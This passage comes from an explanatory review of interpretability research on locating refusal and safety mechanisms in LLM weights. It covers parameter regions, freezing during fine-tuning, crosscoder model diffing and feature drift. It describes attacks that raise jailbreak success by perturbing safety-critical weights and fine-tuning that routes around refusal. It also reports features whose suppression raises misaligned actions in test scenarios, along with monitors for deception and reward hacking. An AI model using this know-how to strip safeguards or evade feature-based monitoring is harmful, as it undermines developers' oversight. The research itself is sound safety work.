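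Wei and colleagues compared their method with linear classifiers trained on individual attention heads. The classifiers for more than half of the heads separated harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But for the same loss of refusal, removing the heads with the best classifiers reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks more than their method did. Many heads evidently carry information about harm without being specific to refusal.

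### Freezing the weights during fine-tuning

If refusal depended only on a fixed set of weights, a developer should be able to preserve it by freezing them. Wei and colleagues tried this while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless instructions, which is often enough to weaken a model's safety training. They froze the weights with the highest safety scores, a much larger set than the isolated 3%, and measured how many harmful requests got through afterwards:

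| Weights frozen | After 10 training examples | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped noticeably with ten examples but hardly at all with 100, even when only a third of the weights could change. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the existing safety mechanism. For instance, if a frozen late layer turns a signal of harm into a refusal, fine-tuning can still stop earlier layers from sending that signal, or change other weights so that they override the refusal. Weights can therefore be necessary for refusal but not enough to maintain it.

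### Ten datasets, ten regions

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, propose three criteria for a meaningful safety region:

- **Reliability:** changing the region changes how the model responds to safety-related requests.
- **Locality:** changing it leaves other abilities alone.
- **Convergent identifiability:** different safety datasets lead to the same region.

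Reliability largely overlaps with necessity, locality is the same as selectivity, and convergent identifiability is the part of stability that concerns data. None of the criteria requires sufficiency in a base model. Earlier studies had tested reliability and locality to some extent, so Li and colleagues focused on whether the regions converge.

They tested four published methods, counting SNIP and Wanda as one. The others select neurons (whole rows or columns of weights), the small added matrices of LoRA, or a run of consecutive layers. For each method that scores weights or neurons, they took the dataset from the original study and sampled nine more from a public collection of harmful requests. They then measured how well the ten resulting regions agreed, using intersection over union (IoU):

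$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{number of weights in every region}}{\text{number of weights in at least one region}}.$$

Suppose three searches select the weights {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 3, 5} and {1, 2, 4, 5}. Any two of these sets share three of the five weights in their union, so each pair has an IoU of 0.6. But all three share only weights 1 and 2, so the three-way IoU is 2/5, or 0.4.

Ten-way overlap is a strict test because each added dataset can only shrink the intersection or enlarge the union. Suppose a safety region exists and each search independently finds 95% of it, with no false positives. Any two searches will then have an IoU of about 0.90, but all ten will share only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of the region. A ten-way score of 0.6 may therefore reflect quite good agreement between pairs of searches.

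Li and colleagues report these ranges across the models they tested:

| Method | What it selects | Ten-way IoU | After removing weights for ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Individual weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Individual weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | LoRA weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The drop in the last column is more informative than the modest scores before it. Li and colleagues subtracted the same set of ordinary-task weights from every region. If those weights had been spread evenly through the regions, the overlap would have stayed about the same. In the example above, removing weight 1 from all three sets leaves one shared weight out of four and lowers the IoU from 0.4 to 0.25. So the weights that all ten searches agreed on were disproportionately ones the model also uses for ordinary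 tasks. The remaining weights, which were supposed to be specific to safety, varied much more from one dataset to another.

The order of adding the datasets also affected whether the regions seemed to converge. With SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding one of the nine sampled datasets last lowered the overlap by only 3.3%, but adding the original study's dataset last lowered it by 23.7%. The nine sampled datasets came from the same source and had nearly identical average meanings, so the agreement between their regions was weak evidence of a general safety region.

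When Li and colleagues limited each dataset to one type of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, SNIP and Wanda found more similar regions for types with more similar meanings, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. The correlations for SafeNeuron were only 0.12 to 0.28, so the subject of the requests cannot explain all of the variation.

### The layers that could not be found again

The layer-level method, SafeLayer, has two stages. The first compares activations on pairs of harmless questions with those on pairs of one harmless and one harmful question. The difference between the two kinds of pair grows rapidly in the middle layers, which suggests that the model is beginning to distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones. Li and colleagues found this pattern with all ten datasets in all four models they tested.

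The second stage tries to locate the "safety layers" exactly. It multiplies the weights in a run of layers by a constant and counts how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound alarming. The run should end where this has the greatest effect on refusals.

Li and colleagues could not reproduce the published refusal counts, either by searching for stock phrases or by asking GPT-4 to judge the replies. The original evaluation code was not available, so differences in how refusals were counted may be partly responsible, but GPT-4's judgements agreed closely with a human rater's. The method also gave inconsistent answers across three sets of questions. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the peaks appeared at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29, depending on the questions. The first stage may well reveal where information about harm becomes available, which is different from finding the layers responsible for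 refusal.

### How much overlap would chance give?

Li and colleagues' overlap scores look low next to a perfect score of 1, but they are far above what random selection would give. If each of ten searches independently selected a random fraction $q$ of the weights, the expected IoU would be about

$$\frac{q^{10}}{1-(1-q)^{10}}.$$

For $q = 0.09$, the largest fraction used with SNIP and Wanda, the score expected by chance is less than one in ten billion. NLSR selects 20% of the LoRA weights, which would give a score of about one in nine million by chance, so even its worst score of 0.01 is far above chance. The methods clearly detect something that persists across datasets.

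The overlap between these regions need not come from safety. One of the two factors in the Wanda score is the size of the weight, which is the same for every dataset. Ten collections of recipes would probably also produce regions with a high overlap, because large weights with consistently large inputs would score highly on all of them. A better baseline would be the overlap the same method finds between regions for ten unrelated sets of ordinary text.

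Subtracting the ordinary-task weights partly provides this control, and the remaining overlap is still well above random. But for SNIP, Wanda and NLSR, every harmful request was paired with a refusal, and refusals have similar wording, so some of the remaining shared weights may just help the model write phrases like "I cannot".

### No region, or poor instruments?

Li and colleagues leave open whether a safety region exists. Refusal may depend on different weights for different requests, or other neurons may take over when a developer freezes the usual ones. A region may also exist but have no sharp boundary. Their experiments measured only which weights the methods selected. Two regions that overlap little could still affect refusal similarly, like the copying circuits with different edges that Bayat Makou and colleagues compared.

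*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) supports the view that no separable safety region exists. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the parts of weight space that alignment changed most amplified safe and useful behaviour equally, and harmful and ordinary requests activated overlapping parts of the model. Like the fall in overlap after subtraction, these results suggest that refusal relies on many of the same mechanisms as ordinary tasks.

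There is also good evidence that SNIP and Wanda miss many of the weights to which safety is most sensitive. In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced the loss on a fixed refusal with the probability that a judge model would classify the model's own reply as safe. They scored each weight by multiplying the gradient of this probability by the standard deviation of the weights, an estimate of how far a weight is likely to move. They then added random noise to the 1% of weights with the highest scores in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The attack success rate rose from 15.3% to 59.1%, compared with 37.6% for weights chosen by SNIP, 36.8% for Wanda and 15.6% for random weights.

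The new score also preserved safety better. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on news classification, changing only the 10% of weights with the lowest scores, the rate of successful attacks rose by 0.8 points. Changing a random 10% raised it by 10.4 points. This contradicts Wei and colleagues' freezing test less than it seems to, because Qi and colleagues froze the other 90% of the model, which is hardly a distinct part.

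In another experiment, they trained only the top 1% of weights in the base version of Llama-3-8B on safe responses. The attack success rate on one benchmark fell from 62.5% to 19.1%, while training a random 1% lowered it only to 55.6%. So training a small set of weights can make a model behave much more safely. This does not show that a developer's ordinary safety training stores the behaviour in the same weights.

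Targeting a different behavior can also produce a more consistent region. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that help a model write harmful answers rather than the weights that help it refuse. They kept the sign of the SNIP score, which let them remove only weights that made harmful answers more likely. They also did not remove weights that were important for ordinary tasks.

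Removing only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-weight model, sharply reduced harmful answers under several jailbreaks. Removing the next-ranked weights or random weights of similar size did not have the same effect. Removing weights that Orgad and colleagues found using only requests for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The weight sets for different harms overlapped substantially with each other, but almost not at all with those for answering trivia questions.

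As a side effect of removing the weights, the models became more cautious, refused more harmless questions about finance and got worse at following instructions. Orgad and colleagues also say that the weights are necessary but not sufficient, because a model that keeps only those weights collapses.

The separation was much clearer in safety-trained models than in their base versions. In Olmo 3 7B, it grew gradually over the training stages. When the researchers also disabled refusal, the separation largely disappeared in the model after supervised fine-tuning, but some of it remained from the DPO stage onwards. Base models can already write harmful text, and safety training seems to have made them rely on a smaller set of weights to do so. This fits the adjusted-machinery hypothesis, except that the adjustment also made an existing ability easier to remove.

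### Does training change only a few weights?

Another way to look for a trained part is to compare the weights before and after training and list those that changed. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this for published models in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. They found that reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO, changed only about 5–30% of the weights. DPO left 81.4% of the weights in Tülu 3 8B unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% of weights unchanged.

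Nearly every layer and weight matrix had a similar share of these changes, apart from the normalisation layers, which hardly changed. Although the changes to each matrix were sparse, they had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated DPO and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got almost the same model, with 94% of the weights equal to within a small tolerance.

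The sparsity seems to depend less on the algorithm than on how closely the training data matches what the model already tends to write. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged in one case, while DPO on unfamiliar data left only 6.8–7.7% unchanged.

Much of the sparsity also comes from rounding. Developers usually store these models in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky explain in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) that a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size usually disappears in this format. A weight of 0.02 would have to move by about 0.00008 for its stored value to change. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, one step moves it by about 0.000003, so this would take about 26 steps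 in the same direction.

Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. The training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where the small changes can add up. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise describes updates that can be nearly dense in the precise copy but about 99% sparse after rounding. These figures are for single steps, and many more weights change over a whole training run.

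Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, measured whole runs with a test designed for bfloat16, and found that reinforcement learning left 36–92% of weights unchanged. Most of the sparsity vanished when they raised the learning rate. But rounding alone doesn't explain which weights visibly change. They compared five models trained from the same checkpoint with different data and algorithms. If two runs change random fractions $p$ and $q$ of the weights, their expected IoU is

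$$\frac{pq}{p+q-pq}.$$

If two runs each change 60% of the weights, the IoU expected by chance is 0.36/0.84, or 0.43. In one layer of the five models, the average IoU between pairs was 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues also found more overlap than chance when they changed the random seed, the data or the algorithm.

This consistency, which safety regions lack, is evidence against treating the changed weights as a functional part. Training on mathematics and training on code changed many of the same weights, so their location reveals little about what the model learned. Zhu and colleagues attribute the consistency to the structure of the pretrained weights, which steers small updates towards certain places. When they rotated the weight matrices in a way that left the network's behaviour unchanged, the extra overlap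 between runs disappeared.

Most of these runs also trained reasoning, not safety. In OLMo 2 1B, supervised fine-tuning, which usually changes most weights, seems to have established the refusal direction. A compact effect also doesn't require a sparse update. For example, the selective MLP change in Jain and colleagues' synthetic safety training may have altered every weight in the matrix.

The full set of weights changed by a stage of training would always pass two of the four tests, sufficiency and necessity. If the stage changed 10% of a model's weights, copying those weights into the earlier checkpoint gives exactly the later model, and restoring their old values undoes the training completely. The set therefore accounts for everything the stage taught, including its effects on style, reasoning and refusal. Finding a refusal part would require a smaller set of these weights that changes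 refusal and little else.

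## Comparing the learned features of base and chat models

Researchers have also compared the features of base and chat models, because they can learn little about what a model learned from where its weights changed. Features are directions in the residual stream that each seem to represent one concept, such as Python code or an apology. This comparison, called model diffing, can reveal changes that nobody thought to test for, because the researcher doesn't have to choose a behaviour in advance.

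### One dictionary for two models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of features from a model's activations. Its encoder computes how active each feature is at each token, and its decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's activity. The dictionary usually has many more features than the residual stream has dimensions, but only a few, often about 100, can be active at once. This restriction encourages each feature to represent something specific.

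In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic extended the idea to two models with the crosscoder, which has one list of features but two decoders. Both models process the same text $x$. From their activations, the crosscoder computes a single activity $f_j(x)$ for each feature $j$, then rebuilds both activations:

$$\tilde h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

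The vectors $b$ are constants. A feature can have a different direction and length in each model, but its activity is always the same in both. If the base model lacks the concept, a base direction would only make the reconstruction worse, so training should shrink $d_j^{\text{base}}$ to zero. The relative decoder norm measures how far this has happened:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)} + 1\right).$$

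*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) calls a feature chat-only if this number is at least 0.9, base-only if it is at most 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. A feature with length 2 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model scores 0.95, so it is chat-only.

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared features, and that many of the exclusive features responded to unrelated kinds of text. They suggest that this happens because features compete for space in the dictionary. A shared feature helps to reconstruct both models' activations, so a feature that helps with only one model's has to be active more often to be worth including.

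### Thousands of features that were not new

Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and it labelled 3,176 features as chat-only. Most of them were artefacts of the L1 penalty, the term in the training objective that keeps few features active:

$$\lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right).$$

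The penalty can delete a concept from the base decoder even though the base model has it, which the researchers call complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 5 units to the chat activation and 0.8 to the base activation, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 2. For a contribution of size $w$, the crosscoder minimises $(5-w)^2 + 2w$ in the chat model, which gives $w = 4$, and $(0.8-w)^2 + 2w$ in the base model, which gives $w = 0$. The feature then looks chat-only, although the concept is also present in the base model at a lower strength.

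The penalty can also split one concept into two features, which Minder and colleagues call latent decoupling. A shared feature with length 1 in both models incurs a penalty of $\lambda f(1+1)$. A chat-only copy and a base-only copy, each with length 1, together incur the same penalty, $\lambda f + \lambda f$. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

To detect both problems, they developed latent scaling. They take a chat-only feature's direction and find the multiple of it that best fits some target $y^m$ in model $m$, over many tokens $x_i$:

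$$\beta_j^m = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i^m \rVert^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}.$$

A ratio near 0 means the feature explains almost nothing in the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. For example, if a feature has activities 1 and 2 at two tokens, and the base activations extend 0.6 and 1.2 units along its direction, the base multiple is 0.6. If the chat multiple is 1, the ratio is 0.6, so the feature isn't really new to the chat model.

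Minder and colleagues computed the ratio twice, once with the crosscoder's reconstruction error as the target and once with the reconstruction itself. A high ratio for the error indicates shrinkage, because the missing concept remains in the base model's error. A high ratio for the reconstruction indicates decoupling, because other features are supplying the concept. They accepted a feature as chat-specific if the first ratio was below 0.2 and the second below 0.5. Most of the 3,176 features failed this test. They found similar problems in Llama 3 models and in a crosscoder that other researchers had trained.

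The remedy was to train the crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of tokens, on average 100 per token here, and sets the rest to zero. Because this rule doesn't penalise the length of the directions, training no longer pushes a weak base direction to shrink. Splitting a concept into two features also now uses two of the limited places instead of one. The new crosscoder produced fewer features labelled chat-only, but most of them passed the check.

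### The features that remained

Several of the surviving features responded to requests that the chat model refuses. One had an activation of 75.8 on "How to build a bomb?" and zero on a statement of dislike for French people. Another had an activation of zero on the bomb question and 47.9 on the statement. When Dumas and colleagues used such features to steer the chat model's answer to "How do I make cheese?", they got different kinds of refusal, one about safety and another about harmful stereotypes. Other features responded to false statements by the user or to questions about the model's own experiences.

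About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the template tokens that mark where messages begin and end, and 67% had at least a third of their activity there. These tokens also mattered when Loos and Eberle swapped stored prompts. The features may not be about the template itself, since a chat model can use those positions to store a summary of the request.

The harmful-request feature looks like the new detector that the added-part hypothesis predicts, but it could also be an old concept that is now active in new places. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder cannot distinguish such a concept from one learned during chat training.

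*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* has a similar limitation. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved parts of the dictionary for each model, which recovered more of the concepts truly exclusive to one model in artificial data but also produced more false positives. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, they found a feature that switched refusals to reproduce copyrighted text on and off. They compared GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, not with its own base model, and Anthropic notes that the method does not determine where such a feature came from.

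### How much chat behaviour the features restore

To find out whether the features affect what the chat model writes, Minder and colleagues combined them with a form of cross-model patching. They took the base model's activation at the middle layer and added the chat directions of a chosen set of features $S$:

$$h_S(x) = h^{\text{base}}(x) + \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

They ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and used KL divergence to measure how far the predictions were from those of the intact chat model. Compared with the base activation alone, using the crosscoder's full reconstruction of the difference reduced this divergence by 59% over whole replies and by 78% over nine tokens near the start.

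The 3,176 most chat-specific features from the BatchTopK crosscoder closed less of the gap. The top half closed 50% of it over those nine tokens, and the bottom half only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the lowest relative norms closed slightly more than the half with the highest, which confirms that the original labels were largely uninformative there. Inserting the chat model's activations at the template tokens, and base activations everywhere else, worked at least as well as the top half of the BatchTopK features.

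This is weaker evidence of sufficiency than it may seem. The later layers came from the chat model, so the experiment did not test whether a base model could use the features. The features' values were also computed partly from the chat model's activations, so the chat model had to run alongside the base model. KL divergence reflects everything that chat training changed, from politeness to formatting, so the 78% does not measure refusal specifically.

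The crosscoder also missed a lot. Over whole replies, the part of the chat activations that it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed. Dumas and colleagues did better with an ordinary SAE trained directly on the difference between the two models' activations. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap, while the remainder closed only 30%. With only strongly chat-specific features, the SAE closed roughly 40–60% of the gap, compared with 10–20% for the crosscoder.

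The full reconstructions of the two kinds of crosscoder closed almost exactly the same share of the gap, but the crosscoders divided the change into different features, so figures like these cannot establish a separable part. The list of parts from either crosscoder depends on its training rule, which is a problem for the stability test.

### Dictionaries that work on both models

A dictionary trained only on a base model usually does quite well on the chat model, which suggests that chat training does not fill the residual stream with new concepts. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each, and measured the share of variance that each dictionary failed to explain.

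Switching from ordinary web text to chats raised this share by about 5%, even with the base model's activations. Switching to the chat model's activations added another 2–3%. Most of the loss therefore came from the unfamiliar text rather than the chat training. The Qwen2.5 dictionaries lost very little in either step, perhaps because the base models had already seen many conversations in pretraining.

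In earlier experiments, however, dictionaries did not transfer between the base and chat versions of the first Gemma 2B model, whose weights differed more than usual. They also failed on a small share of tokens with extremely large activations, such as the marker at the start of a text.

A dictionary could also explain nearly all the variance on average and still miss an important change entirely, because a safety mechanism may be active on very few tokens.

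### The same features, used differently

Galichin and colleagues therefore looked at the tokens where the two models differ most, the roughly 13–17% where the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. The base dictionary still reconstructed the chat activations there, with only 30–70% of the squared error from using the base activation as a guess. But of the features active in either model at a given token, only 10–50% were active in both. The researchers use the term "feature drift" to mean that fine-tuning mostly keeps the existing features but changes when they are active.

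They applied the idea to refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Using a dictionary trained only on the base model, they ranked its features by how much more active they were on harmful than on harmless requests, once in the base model and once in the chat model. Only five of the top 64 features were on both lists. They then combined each list into the closest possible match for the chat model's refusal direction:

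| 64 features chosen using | Cosine similarity to refusal direction | Safety score after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model's activations | 0.51 | About 0.1 | About 50% |
| Base model's activations | 0.34 | About 0.7 | Below 5% |

All the interventions were on the chat model, which started with a safety score of 1.0. Removing the combination of chat-selected features made it answer most harmful requests.

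The result supports the adjusted-machinery hypothesis, but it doesn't prove that the base model already had the parts of a refusal mechanism. A cosine similarity of 0.51 leaves about 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained, and some of that could be new. With 65,536 directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, a dictionary can approximate many vectors that it never learned to represent. Repeating the test with a dictionary of random directions would show how much this flexibility matters. The researchers also didn't test whether the removal was selective, because they measured only whether replies were harmful.

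Feature drift and the chat-only features of Minder and colleagues may reflect the same change. Suppose the base model has a feature for bombs that is active in news reports about attacks, and in the chat model this feature is also active at the template tokens after a request for bomb-making instructions. A base dictionary would show the existing feature active at those tokens. A crosscoder has to give each feature the same activity in both models, so it would need a separate chat-only feature for them. Dumas and colleagues note that crosscoders learn chat-specific features for reused concepts.

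Separating these cases requires controlling for the text as well as the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a method that starts with a base model's dictionary and trains it further in stages: on the base model with the fine-tuning text, on the fine-tuned model with the original text, and finally on the fine-tuned model with the fine-tuning text. A feature that appears only at the last stage probably came from fine-tuning. According to the survey, all these methods depend on whether the dictionary describes the model's activations faithfully.

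### Narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces

Crosscoders have trouble with fine-tuning on a narrow subject, because the resulting changes are small and contribute little to the reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a second term to the objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\lVert (h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}) - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\, z_\Delta \right\rVert^2.$$

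Here $W_{\text{ft}}$ and $W_{\text{base}}$ are the two decoders, and $z_\Delta$ contains the activations of the features reserved for differences. The term rewards the crosscoder for explaining what changed, even if the change is small. Kassem and colleagues studied ten narrowly fine-tuned models, most of them made from chat models. They examined the three features with the most one-sided decoders and found that some controlled the trained behaviour. In models with emergent misalignment, one such feature responded to toxic role-play and another to apologies and refusals.

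A much simpler method also works on such models. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran each model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. Although the texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, adding this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text like its fine-tuning data. For example, a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes answered an unrelated request with something like a baking manual.

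The researchers gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained to do. With five chances to question the models, it identified the general subject in 91% of cases. An agent without the activation differences did so in 39%, even with 50 chances. This is the clearest case so far of comparing models' internals helping an inspector more than behavioural tests do.

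But the traces seem to come from overfitting. When every training example concerns cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing "cakes" all the time. In a test of this explanation, replacing the fine-tuned model's activation along the difference direction with the base model's worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data in all three models, but improved predictions on ordinary web text in two of them. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace. When the mix contained equal amounts of unrelated text and fine-tuning data, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject of the fine-tuning, although some models also learned the false facts less well.

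It is therefore doubtful that the method extends to realistic training. The researchers found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects at once. Training on a broader specialist field left weaker traces that were still partly readable. They warn against using narrowly trained models as stand-ins for chat models, but expect these models to remain useful for testing methods if researchers make their training traces harder to read.

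The warning also applies to some of the patching evidence. Haseeb and Tahir's misaligned models each learned from one kind of bad advice, so the few heads that carried much of the change may partly reflect the narrowness of the data. Safety training data falls between narrow and broad. Its harmful requests cover many subjects, but the refusals often begin the same way, and developers usually mix these examples with much other data.

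The effects of narrow training can also spread to other behaviours through features that point in similar directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an explanation of emergent misalignment in which strengthening one feature also strengthens those that overlap with it. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the half of a training set closest to toxic features reduced misaligned outputs from 87 to 57, a larger reduction than removing the same number of examples at random. If features overlap this way, changing one without affecting others may be difficult.

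### Comparisons inside production models

AI labs have begun to compare features across the training of their own models. For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025), Anthropic researchers trained one dictionary on the middle layer of a snapshot taken during post-training and checked that it worked about equally well on other snapshots. They then looked for the features whose activity differed most between an early post-training snapshot and the final model.

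On ordinary documents like those used in pretraining, very little had changed. On random chat questions, the features that increased the most were about the format of the conversation. In artificial scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, a feature for fake or suspicious content increased the most, followed by one for refusals and cautious language. Features linked to misaligned AI characters became less active in these scenarios. We would expect feature drift to produce changes that depend this much on the type of text, but both snapshots came from after pretraining, so we cannot tell from this comparison what the base model already had.

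Anthropic also tested whether some of these features influenced behaviour. The final model took no misaligned actions in 100 such scenarios. The researchers then suppressed, one at a time, features and other directions linked to recognising a test or a fictional situation. Suppressing some of them raised the rate of misaligned actions to as much as 8–9%, while suppressing ten random features left it at zero. In the earlier snapshot, however, the features only weakly predicted which replies would be misaligned. The features evidently contribute to the model's good behaviour in these tests but account for a small part of it.

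*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) examines directions for emotions in the same model. Post-training made the directions for "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active, and those for "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active. Anthropic's researchers suggest that models first develop such representations in pretraining, because predicting what people write takes some grasp of emotion. If so, this is another case of post-training changing how much a model uses representations it already had.

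Anthropic has also used features to monitor a model during training. *Section 4b*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that an automated system regularly sampled transcripts from post-training and checked them for features linked to deception, reward hacking and other concerns. These checks can alert developers to a change without requiring them to find a separable part. Thorough checking is still difficult. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which relate to syntax or word choice and are irrelevant to safety.
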